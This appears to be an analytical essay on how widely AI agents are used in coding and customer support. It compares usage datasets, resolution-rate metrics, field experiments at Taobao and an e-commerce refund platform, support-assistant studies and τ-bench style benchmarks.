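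If programmers' skills explained the lead in coding, other people should do much worse with the same agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig and colleagues, tests this using data from about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model read each transcript and estimated the user's occupation, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. The researchers told it not to treat coding as evidence that the user was a programmer, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer. The model also judged whether the session had succeeded. The strictest category, verified success, required firm proof, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

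Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly exceeded it. The software group reached at least partial success 89% of the time and everyone else 88%. Success rates rose over the seven months, but the five-point gap did not change.

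Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must apply to reconcile accounts is an expert by this measure. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

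Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so working knowledge of the field is nearly as useful as mastery. Hitzig and colleagues describe these returns to expertise as persistent, not rising. They add that a future decline in them would suggest models had begun to supply the judgment users now bring.

Some of the link between expertise and success may come from the measurement. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, and a session with verified results is more likely to contain the evidence required for verified success. Experts also bring different work than novices. A typical expert prompt set off 12 actions and a novice prompt about five, a difference of 140%. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other differences, each step up the expertise scale went with only 9%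 more actions, or about 41% over the whole scale.

The non-programmers in the study had chosen to use a coding tool, so a random office worker would probably do worse. The researchers could not see whether anybody used the code afterward. Even so, the result counts against the idea that coding agents are useful because their users can program, though programmers may still be more likely to start using them.

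The interviews at Anthropic's customers include similar cases. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who, with no programming experience, built a program that monitors filtration rates and learned from Claude that the language it was written in was called Python. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out the cost. People outside software can now build tools, but someone still has to maintain them.

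### What each view predicts

If the tasks matter most, agents should spread next to work that is easy to check, whichever field it belongs to. If users and data matter most, agents should spread to any field once its firms have connected their records and trained their workers, even if its results are hard to check. These predictions differ only for fields that have one advantage without the other.

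| Example | Records in one place? | Quick to check? | Task view | Users-and-data view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes and refunds | Mostly | Yes | Early | Early |
| Matching payments to invoices across several unconnected systems | No | Yes | Soon | After someone connects the systems |
| Drafting contracts from a well-kept archive | Yes | No | Late | Soon, once lawyers have training |
| Long sales negotiations | No | No | Late | After someone connects the records |

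Progress in coding or support can't show which view is right, and neither can much of SaaStr's evidence. SaaStr attributes software's lead to both data access and results that a team can verify in seconds. It explains the rise of AI in insurance by structured data, document-heavy work and clear signs that the investment paid off, which supporters of either view could accept.

Anthropic offers something closer to a test, because the company has rebuilt much of its work around agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread. The same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Under the task view, sales and contracts should be late to benefit from agents, so these gains favor the explanation based on users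 and data. However, Anthropic has an interest in the result, and a company in high demand might have closed more sales per person anyway. The study also found that even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read all their agents' output, so connecting the records did not remove the work of checking.

A better test holds one factor constant and varies the other. Social scientists who analyze data make this possible, since many do similar work but only some use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March. While 81% had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and those at top universities were 40% more likely than others. Differences in the work itself could explain some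 of these gaps, but probably not all. The gaps suggest that the user's surroundings matter, as does the one Johnston and colleagues found between OpenAI's staff and outside users of Codex.

Anthropic then ran a field experiment, reported in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). It recruited researchers who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. They were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether their results held up (39% against 28%). Because Anthropic assigned the tool at random, having access to it caused the difference, which the task view alone does not explain. The effect was modest, though, and for each task more than half of those given Claude Code still did not use AI.

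After six months, the group had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. A supporter of the task view could reply that agents speed up the coding, which is easy to check, and leave the paper's argument to the researcher. Social science papers also often take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers.

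## How concentrated agent use is, and how the answer depends on what is counted

Both explanations assume that coding and customer support lead in agent use. Coding ranks first in most datasets. Support comes second by some measures but makes up only a few percent of agent use by others, because some researchers counted tool calls and others counted conversations, job tasks, companies or revenue.

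Three of the main datasets come from Anthropic and cover only the use of its own models. The company's study of agent autonomy counted tool calls. Its Economic Index, which it updates every few months, counts conversations and requests. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined Index data with a list of the tasks in each US occupation to build a measure called observed exposure.

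Other researchers have counted firms, products and money. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of people who build agents. Tan ranked uses of AI by the revenue of start-ups.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Sample | What comes first |
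|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agent study | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | 998,481 calls | Software engineering, nearly 50% |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | 5–12 February 2026 | Conversations on Claude.ai | 1 million | Computer and mathematical tasks, 35% |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | November 2025 | Requests from other companies' software | Part of Anthropic's own traffic | Computer and mathematical tasks, 46% |
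| Massenkoff and McCrory | Published March 2026 | Tasks within each occupation | About 800 occupations | Computer programmers, 74.5% |
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms | Nationally representative US survey | Sales and marketing, 52% of adopters |
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | Agents in use | 69 agents | Technology, 48% |
| Tan | Published April 2026 | Start-up revenue | Leading AI start-ups with large customers | Coding, by nearly ten times |

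Only the Census survey represents a whole population, and it covers AI in general rather than agents. The other figures depend on who uses Claude, who answered a survey that circulated partly through the researchers' own networks, or which start-ups shared their sales figures.

### Tool calls

Anthropic randomly sampled tool calls from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Claude classified each call by field and estimated its risk and how independently the agent was working. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

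About half of the calls fell outside software engineering, so headlines such as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstated the result. Call counts are also a poor guide to how many people or firms use agents. As Anthropic acknowledges, sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as a coding agent that edits the same files repeatedly.

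The same problem arises within coding, where a sample of calls would include far more from a long turn than from a typical one. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, takes about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, or about 60 times the median. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that new users and people returning to work after the holidays brought smaller jobs.

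Some of the calls may not be real work. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and it believes many of the riskiest actions in the sample, such as attempts to steal data, were security tests.

In the same study, about 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

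These figures fit the view that the tasks explain the lead, which predicts that firms will hand over work that people can oversee and undo. But they fit the view based on users and data almost as well. Programmers keep old versions of their files, so any sample that is half coding will contain few irreversible actions, whatever the reason for coding's lead. Firms can also make an agent's work reversible by denying it tools that could do lasting damage. A better test would be whether fields with fewer irreversible actions adopted agents sooner.

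The 73% figure for human involvement is uncertain. Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the share as an upper limit. Support conversations may be especially hard to classify, because a customer is writing even when no employee is watching. But the share could also be too low, because people may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

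Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Similarly, in Demirer and colleagues' model, the worker checks only the last step of a chain.

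Irreversible actions make up 0.8% of calls, but they can affect a much larger share of jobs. If every call were equally likely to be irreversible, a session of 100 calls would contain at least one such action about 55% of the time, compared with 3% for a chat of four calls. Irreversible actions almost certainly cluster in particular kinds of work, so the true figure for coding is probably lower.

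### Conversations and requests

The Economic Index matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Most coding falls under computer and mathematical occupations.

For the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to data on how they used Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of these respondents but only 4% of US jobs. Anthropic calls the 30% comparable to these occupations' share of Claude usage.

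An occupation's share of use depends on whether one counts people or their tasks. Managers were 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. A manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet counts as a manager in the survey, but the usage data classify the session under whichever occupation normally does that task.

Counting what Claude produces gives another answer. About a sixth of conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, resulted in code or other technical work, but that count excludes Claude Code. The number of messages needed for the same kind of output also varies by product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

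The 35% figure for coding in the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, is for Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Coding was moving from the website to the API, where its share had grown by 14% since August 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the January edition, *Economic primitives*, coding made up 44% of API traffic in August 2025. If the 14% is a relative increase, the share had reached about 50% by February, which would match the tool-call study.

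That estimate is rough because the two editions are not fully consistent. *Learning curves* also reports that coding's share on Claude.ai had fallen by 18% since August, which implies an August share of about 43%. But *Economic primitives* puts the peak at 40%, in March 2025.

Anthropic (2026) puts coding at 46% of API traffic in November 2025. One task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for one in ten requests. Office and administrative support made up 13%, three points more than in August. In the US job classification, that group includes customer service representatives along with clerks and secretaries, so customer support probably made up well under 13% of API traffic. However, some support work can be counted in other groups. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found that part of a rise in management tasks came from people answering customers' questions.

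API use looks more or less concentrated depending on how finely one divides the work. Coding's share of traffic grew between November and February, but the share of the ten most common tasks rose only from 32% to 33%. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, which the Index labels as different tasks, so growth in coding adds to many categories at once.

Use through the API was also more automated than use on Claude.ai. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API followed automated patterns, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The Claude.ai share was 45% by November. *Learning curves* reports that automation in the API then fell sharply, so 77% is probably too high for 2026.

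The growth of Claude Code in API traffic may explain the decrease. Programmers often redirect the agent while it works, and the Index counts this as augmentation. If so, the average API request became less automated even as coding became more automated than it had been in the chat window. Anthropic reports that coding tasks are moving from the website into more automated workflows.

Some smaller uses of the API at least doubled their share between November and February. These included sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting e-mails to them, and automated trading and market monitoring.

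### Tasks within an occupation

Observed exposure estimates how much of each occupation's work people already do with AI. To build it, Massenkoff and McCrory started from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which rated whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it needed extra software built around it, and 0 if it could not.

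Anthropic counts a task as covered if it is rated as one AI could speed up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the working time each takes.

Suppose a support worker spends 50% of the time answering billing questions, 30% writing up complaints and 20% training colleagues, though real scores come from many more tasks. If AI use is automated for the first task, augmentative for the second and absent for the third, the job scores 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

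Computer programmers rank first at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero because their tasks appear too rarely in Claude's data.

Since augmentation gets half weight, a job in which AI helped with every task but automated none would score 50%. Any higher score requires automated use. The 70.1% score for customer service representatives therefore implies automated use in tasks that take up at least 40% of their time. For programmers, the minimum is 49%.

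That doesn't mean AI does 40% of the work in call centers, because a task counts as covered once it is used enough in Claude's data, regardless of how many employers that use comes from or how often people still do the task by hand. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* treats the ranking as a list of the jobs most at risk, and Massenkoff and McCrory also describe observed exposure as a measure of displacement risk. But they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

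Observed exposure scores for broad groups of occupations are much lower. Even computer and mathematical occupations, the group that uses Claude most, together score only 33%, though Eloundou and colleagues' ratings suggest that AI could speed up 94% of their tasks. Programmers belong to this group, but their high score doesn't represent the other occupations in it.

When the June 2026 survey asked people what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, their answers generally exceeded observed exposure across occupations. Observed exposure, by contrast, measures what people already do with AI. Anthropic adds that the survey overrepresents heavy users and that not everybody does every task in their occupation.

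### Why support ranks second by exposure but low by tool calls

Customer service accounts for at most a few percent of tool calls, yet its workers rank second by exposure. The share of tool calls measures support against everything agents do, while exposure measures how much of a support worker's job AI performs. Agents could handle most of a job's tasks and still make few tool calls if the occupation is small or each task takes only a few steps.

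The exposure measure suits support in other ways. It gives full weight to automated workflows, where Anthropic saw Claude doing a large share of customer service tasks, such as help with payment and billing. Once a task has enough use to count, further use of the same kind adds nothing to the score. If the number of bug fixes in the data grew tenfold, the programmers' score would stay the same, but coding's share of tool calls would rise. An agent may also reply to a customer without a tool call, because the model can just write text.

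An invented example shows how much the number of calls per job matters. Suppose that in one day agents handle 1,000 coding sessions with 100 calls each and 5,000 support chats with four calls each. A hundred calls is plausible for coding, since Hitzig and colleagues found that a typical expert prompt set off 12 actions, so eight such prompts would produce 96. Four calls are enough to identify a customer, read an order, check the refund rule and pay the refund. The dollar figures are guesses from the earlier cost model, in which a bug fix costs $5 with an agent and $200 with a person, and a support ticket costs $1 with an agent and $6 with a person.

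| What is counted | Coding | Support | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 100,000 | 20,000 | 83% |
| Sessions or chats | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| Cost of the agents | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Cost of people doing the same work | $200,000 | $30,000 | 87% |

All four rows describe the same day, in which support handles five times as many jobs as coding but coding makes five times as many tool calls. Coding's share of tool calls may be closer to its share of the economic value than its share of sessions is, because a bug fix replaces much more human work than a refund does (last row).

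The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's sample. Suppose customer service made up 3% of tool calls and software engineering 50%. If a support chat took four calls and a coding session 100, there would be three chats for every two coding sessions. If a chat took ten calls and a coding session still took 100, there would be three chats for every five coding sessions. Anthropic cannot say which ratio is closer, because it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions.

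Anthropic can count sessions in Claude Code, its own product, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Customer support has no equivalent figure.

### Revenue, firms and products

Tan found that coding brought in nearly ten times as much revenue as any other use, with support and search next. Her data combine private figures from start-ups, public information, and anonymized notes from a16z's conversations with start-ups and large companies. By her count, 29% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, and about 19% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies were paying customers of a leading AI start-up and had its product in use.

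The ranking leaves out some spending on AI. It probably understates search, because many people use ChatGPT for search and Tan does not count that revenue. Including Claude Code and Codex would add to coding's total. Some support revenue may also be missing, because established software companies sell support agents.

A high revenue share could come from high prices or from heavy use. At the prices in the invented example, coding would earn ten times as much as support only if agents handled two coding sessions for every support chat. If coding sessions cost $10 each, one session per chat would be enough. Employers are willing to pay a lot to make expensive engineers faster, so price probably accounts for part of the revenue gap.

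The Census survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. During the survey period, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function, and Bonney and colleagues report that adoption was likely to reach 22% within six months. Weighted by employment, the share of firms using AI was 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60%.

The most common use among adopters was sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Customer support was not in the top three, so no more than 41% of adopters used AI there. About 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing, and about 7% used it in IT.

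Coding's lower rank in this survey is unsurprising, since most firms employ no programmers but nearly all sell something. The survey also counts any kind of AI, so a bakery that asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as much as a software company whose agents write most of its code.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of adopters used AI solely to augment tasks. At most a third of adopters, or about 6% of all firms, had handed over a task completely. These figures count firms, while Anthropic's 77% for automated API use counts requests from firms that have built Claude into their own software. If 99 firms used a chatbot for drafts and one firm sent a million automated requests a day, nearly all requests would be automated even though 99% of the firms used AI only to augment tasks.

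In the same survey, employees at 23% of firms used AI in their work, mostly for writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. That is more than the 18% of firms that used AI in a business function, so some workers use it before their employer formally adopts it. Some firms also use AI in a function while their workers do not use it in their own tasks.

Pan and colleagues counted agents. Of the 306 practitioners who answered their survey, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot. The researchers could identify the fields of use for 69 of those agents, and they found 26 fields in all. Technology had the largest share at 48%, followed by finance and banking at 44% and corporate services at 42%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an agent could belong to several fields.

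These results suggest much less concentration than the tool calls do, but the sample is small. Each of the three leading fields includes about 30 of the 69 agents, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. The fields also mix industries with business functions, so a support agent at a bank could count under both finance and corporate services, and a coding agent there might too.

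Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and social media, and they acknowledge that the sample probably skews toward their professional networks. Four of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which may have raised the share for finance. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are from 2025, before much of the growth in coding agents.

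The survey helps explain the tool-call figures. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so they would account for few of the calls in a sample. Many fields may already have working agents even though coding agents make most of the calls. The agents also varied widely in how many people they served, with 43% serving hundreds of users and 26% serving between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. Counting each agent once hides this variation, just as counting each firm once hides differences in firm size.

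### What nobody has counted

No dataset counts finished jobs in the same way across fields. Anthropic's data come closest to comparing fields on a single scale, but cover only requests to Claude. A company may use Claude for coding and another developer's model for support. Claude is popular with programmers, so the data probably make coding look more dominant than it is across all AI models.

There is also no measure of how much of a field's total work agents do. For support, this would mean comparing the number of conversations an agent finished without help in a month with the total number that month. Public GitHub projects provide part of the answer for software, since anyone can look for signs of agents in their pull requests, but private company code is harder to study. Support records belong to individual companies and their suppliers. Sellers of support agents publish resolution rates,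 but they choose which customers to include and what counts as resolved.

Even a complete count of jobs would not measure how well the agents did them. Usage data can record that an agent issued a refund or changed a file, but they rarely record whether the customer had to write again the next day or the team discarded the code a week later.

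## How well agents perform in customer support

Support teams usually judge an agent by its resolution rate, the share of conversations it settles without a human. Agent vendors choose what counts as settled, so field experiments that compare agents with human workers on similar conversations are more informative. In the most detailed one, on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao in 2024, the agent saved time and customers returned with the same problem about as often as before, but they liked the service less.

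### Who decides that a problem is solved

An older measure, deflection, counts every conversation that never reaches a human worker, whether or not the customer got help. A customer who gives up after useless replies raises the deflection rate. A resolution rate should not count that conversation as resolved, so somebody has to judge whether the agent solved the problem.

*Autonomous AI agents in customer support* (Nesterenko, 2026) describes three points at which a firm can count a conversation as resolved: when the agent has answered, when the customer then stays quiet for a set period, or when the customer or a reviewer confirms that the answer worked. Sellers often use the quiet period, presumably because many customers never say whether an answer helped, but a silent customer may have phoned instead.

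Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, according to Macha, a rival seller. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or writes nothing for 24 hours after it. CoSupport, the seller Nesterenko works for, waits 72 hours and charges $0.50. Zendesk, a large maker of support software, also waits 72 hours and charges from about $1.50, according to BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model*. Zendesk then uses a language model to check that the agent solved the problem. Zendesk loses revenue when this check is strict, though buyers can read the conversations and complain if it is lax.

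Charging per resolution protects buyers from paying for failures, but it also gives sellers a reason to make escalation difficult. Salesforce, a business software company, runs its own agent, Agentforce, on its help site. It deliberately raised the share of conversations the agent escalates from 1% to about 5% so that customers would reach a person sooner. That probably lowered the agent's resolution rate, even if it improved the service.

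A hypothetical example shows how much the rule for counting a chat as resolved matters. Suppose a shop receives 12,000 support chats in a month. It sends 2,000 sensitive ones directly to its staff and gives the agent the other 10,000. The agent escalates 3,000 of these, and 500 customers leave before it answers. The remaining 6,500 get an answer. Of those customers, 800 contact the shop again about the same problem within 24 hours, another 500 within 72 hours, and another 700 within a week. Only 1,800 say the answer helped.

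| Rule | Chats that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The chat never reached a human (deflection) | 7,000 of 10,000 | 70% |
| The agent gave an answer | 6,500 of 10,000 | 65% |
| No further contact for 24 hours | 5,700 of 10,000 | 57% |
| No further contact for 72 hours | 5,200 of 10,000 | 52% |
| No further contact for a week | 4,500 of 10,000 | 45% |
| No further contact for a week, out of all chats | 4,500 of 12,000 | 37.5% |
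| The customer said the answer helped | 1,800 of 10,000 | 18% |

At $0.99 per resolution with a 24-hour quiet period, the shop pays $5,643, including $1,188 for 1,200 customers who came back later in the week. Under CoSupport's rules, a customer who writes again after the quiet period opens a new ticket, so the seller could charge a second fee for the same problem.

### The rates that sellers publish

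Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 54% for its AI agent, Fin, in April 2025, and 67% across more than 7,000 support teams by March 2026. Salesforce bought the company, by then renamed Fin, in September 2026 and reported an average of 76%, according to SiteGPT's *Intercom Fin AI Agent Pricing 2026*.

The trend could reflect better models, tidier help documents, or a change in the kinds of firm that buy Fin. Intercom credits the agent and points out that the rate rose even as Fin took on harder questions. But it also said in March that it had broadened its definition of success as Fin improved. If the 76% figure uses the broader definition, part of the rise comes from counting more outcomes as successes.

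Nesterenko found resolution rates between 63% and 85% in Salesforce's own publications, all for Agentforce on the same help site. The 85% dates from July 2025, and the 63% comes from a page Nesterenko read in November 2026. A difference in counting is a more likely explanation than a decline in the agent's performance. The lower figure covers conversations the agent resolved "instantly". Weekly counts on the same page use the loosest of the three rules, under which a conversation is resolved if the agent answered the question.

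Salesforce also grades individual answers for relevance, correctness and completeness, which is a better measure of quality. In October 2025, 60% of answers passed, compared with 76% in the most recent test. The company says the score looks low partly because the test includes small talk and off-topic questions.

ServiceNow, another business software firm, claims that its agent handles more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests. Many such requests are for password resets or software access, which are easier to handle than the complaints an online shop receives.

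There are few independent estimates of the share of all support work that agents finish. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* study of Zendesk calculates benefits for a hypothetical company whose agents resolve 30% of inquiries. That is less than half of Fin's advertised rate, perhaps because the company's total includes many inquiries that no firm would give to an agent.

### The Taobao experiment

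Alibaba's August 2024 trial of its agent covered 647 customer service workers. A lottery based on employee numbers selected 302 of them to supervise the agent on standardized chats and handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without it. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first half of August, before the agent was introduced, to the second half. Of the 680,676 chats in their data, 39,432 (5.8%) were suitable for the agent.

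The measures of quality were the customer's rating, from one to five, and whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, and 43% of customers came back within the week. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and the average rating was 3.57.

Workers with the agent finished the chats suited to it about 15% faster than those without it, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of about five points. The increase became significant when Wang and colleagues analyzed the same chats by the hour instead of by the day. So the agent's effect on whether problems stay solved is less certain than their summary, "limited effects", suggests.

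Wang and colleagues treat their logarithmic estimates for duration as percentages. The percentages here are converted from the logarithms, so some differ from theirs. For example, their 64.6% reduction for chats the agent finished alone becomes 48%.

The agent handled 11,069 chats, and a human took over 65% of them. To evaluate these chats, Wang and colleagues matched each one with a similar chat handled by a worker without the agent.

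| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Software escalated it because the problem was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated it because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
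| The supervisor took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |

When the agent couldn't solve a problem, a human could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. Rescues mostly failed when the customer was already upset. The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat, and the workers who then took over sent about nine messages instead of ten and put less effort into finding information or proposing solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers considered these chats hopeless. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and the damage was smaller.

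The study randomized which workers had the agent but not which chats escalated, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The matching could not account for how angry a customer would become during the chat. Emotional escalations always involve an unhappy customer, but the chats matched to them may not, so some of the 0.93-point drop is probably due to the customers rather than the agent.

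That problem can't explain the ratings of chats the agent finished alone, which were presumably easier than average. These customers came back no more often than others, and their chats took half as long, but they gave much lower ratings. Chats in which no human took over accounted for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, when each drop is weighted by its share of the agent's chats. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's style of communication. Customers may also give a machine lower ratings just because it is a machine.

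In the experiment, workers with the agent also did better on the chats it did not handle, finishing them about 2% faster and receiving ratings 0.09 points higher. They switched to other conversations less often and spent about six seconds less per chat away from the customer. Their pay may have encouraged this, since it depended on quality only for these chats. The gains were small but applied to 94% of all chats. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly, and the average chat was 3% shorter.

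The agent finished 35% of the chats it was given, which were only about 6% of all chats, so it completed roughly 2% of the total alone. If the customers in those finished chats contacted support again within a week at Taobao's average rate of 43%, only about a fifth of the agent's chats ended with neither a human takeover nor a repeat contact. Human workers would also do worse on this stricter test, since the 43% is an average across all customers. The system dates from the first months of support agents, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with a 2026 agent.

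### An experiment with refunds

In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang report a much larger trial of a narrower task, with nearly one million customers of a leading global e-commerce platform. An AI agent examined the evidence for each refund request and offered some customers a partial refund while letting them keep the goods. Customers in the control group had to return the item to get a full refund.

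The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing returns, and the customers who got the offer went on to buy more. The net effect on profit was positive. Fang and colleagues also found signs that customers had begun to behave strategically, for instance by claiming refunds they would not otherwise have sought.

The trial compared two refund policies as well as two ways of deciding claims. Customers might have been just as pleased with a partial refund and no return if a person had offered it, so the gain doesn't show that the agent judges claims better than a worker. But having a person review every request would add to the platform's costs, so the platform may be able to afford the policy only because it uses the agent.

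Customers who try to exploit the system are a particular risk for automated refunds, since they can now use AI to fake a photograph of broken goods. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) studied this kind of fraud through interviews with 29 people who handle after-sales service for Chinese merchants and platforms. The long-term profit from automated refunds depends partly on how quickly customers learn what the agent will accept.

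### Assistants that help human workers

The most widely cited evidence on AI in support concerns assistants rather than agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support workers at a large firm that sells business software. The firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies in stages from late 2020, so some workers had it months before others. The assistant's training data included conversations by the firm's best workers. Keegan describes the study in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case*.

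An AI assistant raised customer support workers' productivity, measured mainly by problems resolved per hour, by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained most. Experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work slipped a little. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT.

Alibaba tested its own assistant in January and February 2024 on 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience. Ni and colleagues report that access to it cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by about 8% and the length of the whole chat by 1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points, and the share of customers who came back within three days did not change. Using the suggestions had about four times the effect of just having them on screen.

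The weakest workers gained the most here as well, but the best fifth did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. They also spent longer away from each customer, perhaps because the suggestions interrupted a routine that already worked.

In a year-long trial with 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found that an AI assistant made replies 22% faster and also more empathetic. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarizes the results. Customers with repeat complaints were hardly any happier, because better messages couldn't fix recurring delivery problems. Slower replies worked better for customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot, because they distrusted very fast replies and suspected that they were still talking to a machine.

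These results don't show that an agent could do the work alone, because the workers chose which suggestions to send. In Alibaba's trial, they used a suggestion in only about one chat in five. They probably ignored some good ones too, so that figure doesn't measure the assistant's accuracy. Even an assistant that had the right reply in only one chat in five could raise the average worker's output, though it would fail four out of five customers if it worked unsupervised.

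The gains also came largely from bringing new workers closer to the level of experienced ones. An agent working alone has to match experienced workers, including on unusual cases. On Taobao, the assistant raised ratings slightly and the agent lowered them by ten times as much, though the two trials covered different workers and kinds of chat.

### What agents can do in tests

Sierra's τ-bench, which tests agents with simulated customers, gives a more current picture than the field experiments. To pass a task, an agent has to give the customer all the necessary information and leave the database in the right state. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks, and succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

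The best models now do far better. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the tasks into Japanese and corrected them. On this version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the shop tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks, in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone connection.

They also found that about 10% of the original airline and shop tasks were faulty. In some, the customer's instructions did not make clear which payment card to use, so the agent had to guess. The original scoring program also discarded attempts in which an agent repeatedly returned nothing. One small model scored 93.3% on the airline tasks with those attempts discarded, but 28.7% when they counted as failures. Strong models' scores changed much less.

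The simulated customers cause errors too. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are an unreliable substitute for real people. In the Japanese shop tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts. An AI judge attributed 23 of these failures to the agent and 36 to the simulated customer. By that count, the agent was at fault in about 7% of attempts. Real customers might be more confusing than simulated ones, though, and would certainly be more varied.

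Agents score high on shop and airline tasks when they have a short rulebook. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* gives the agent 698 internal documents from an invented bank. A typical task requires information from about 19 of them and nine to ten tool calls. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks. It passed only about 40% even when Sierra gave it the right documents, so finding them was not the only difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. By December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

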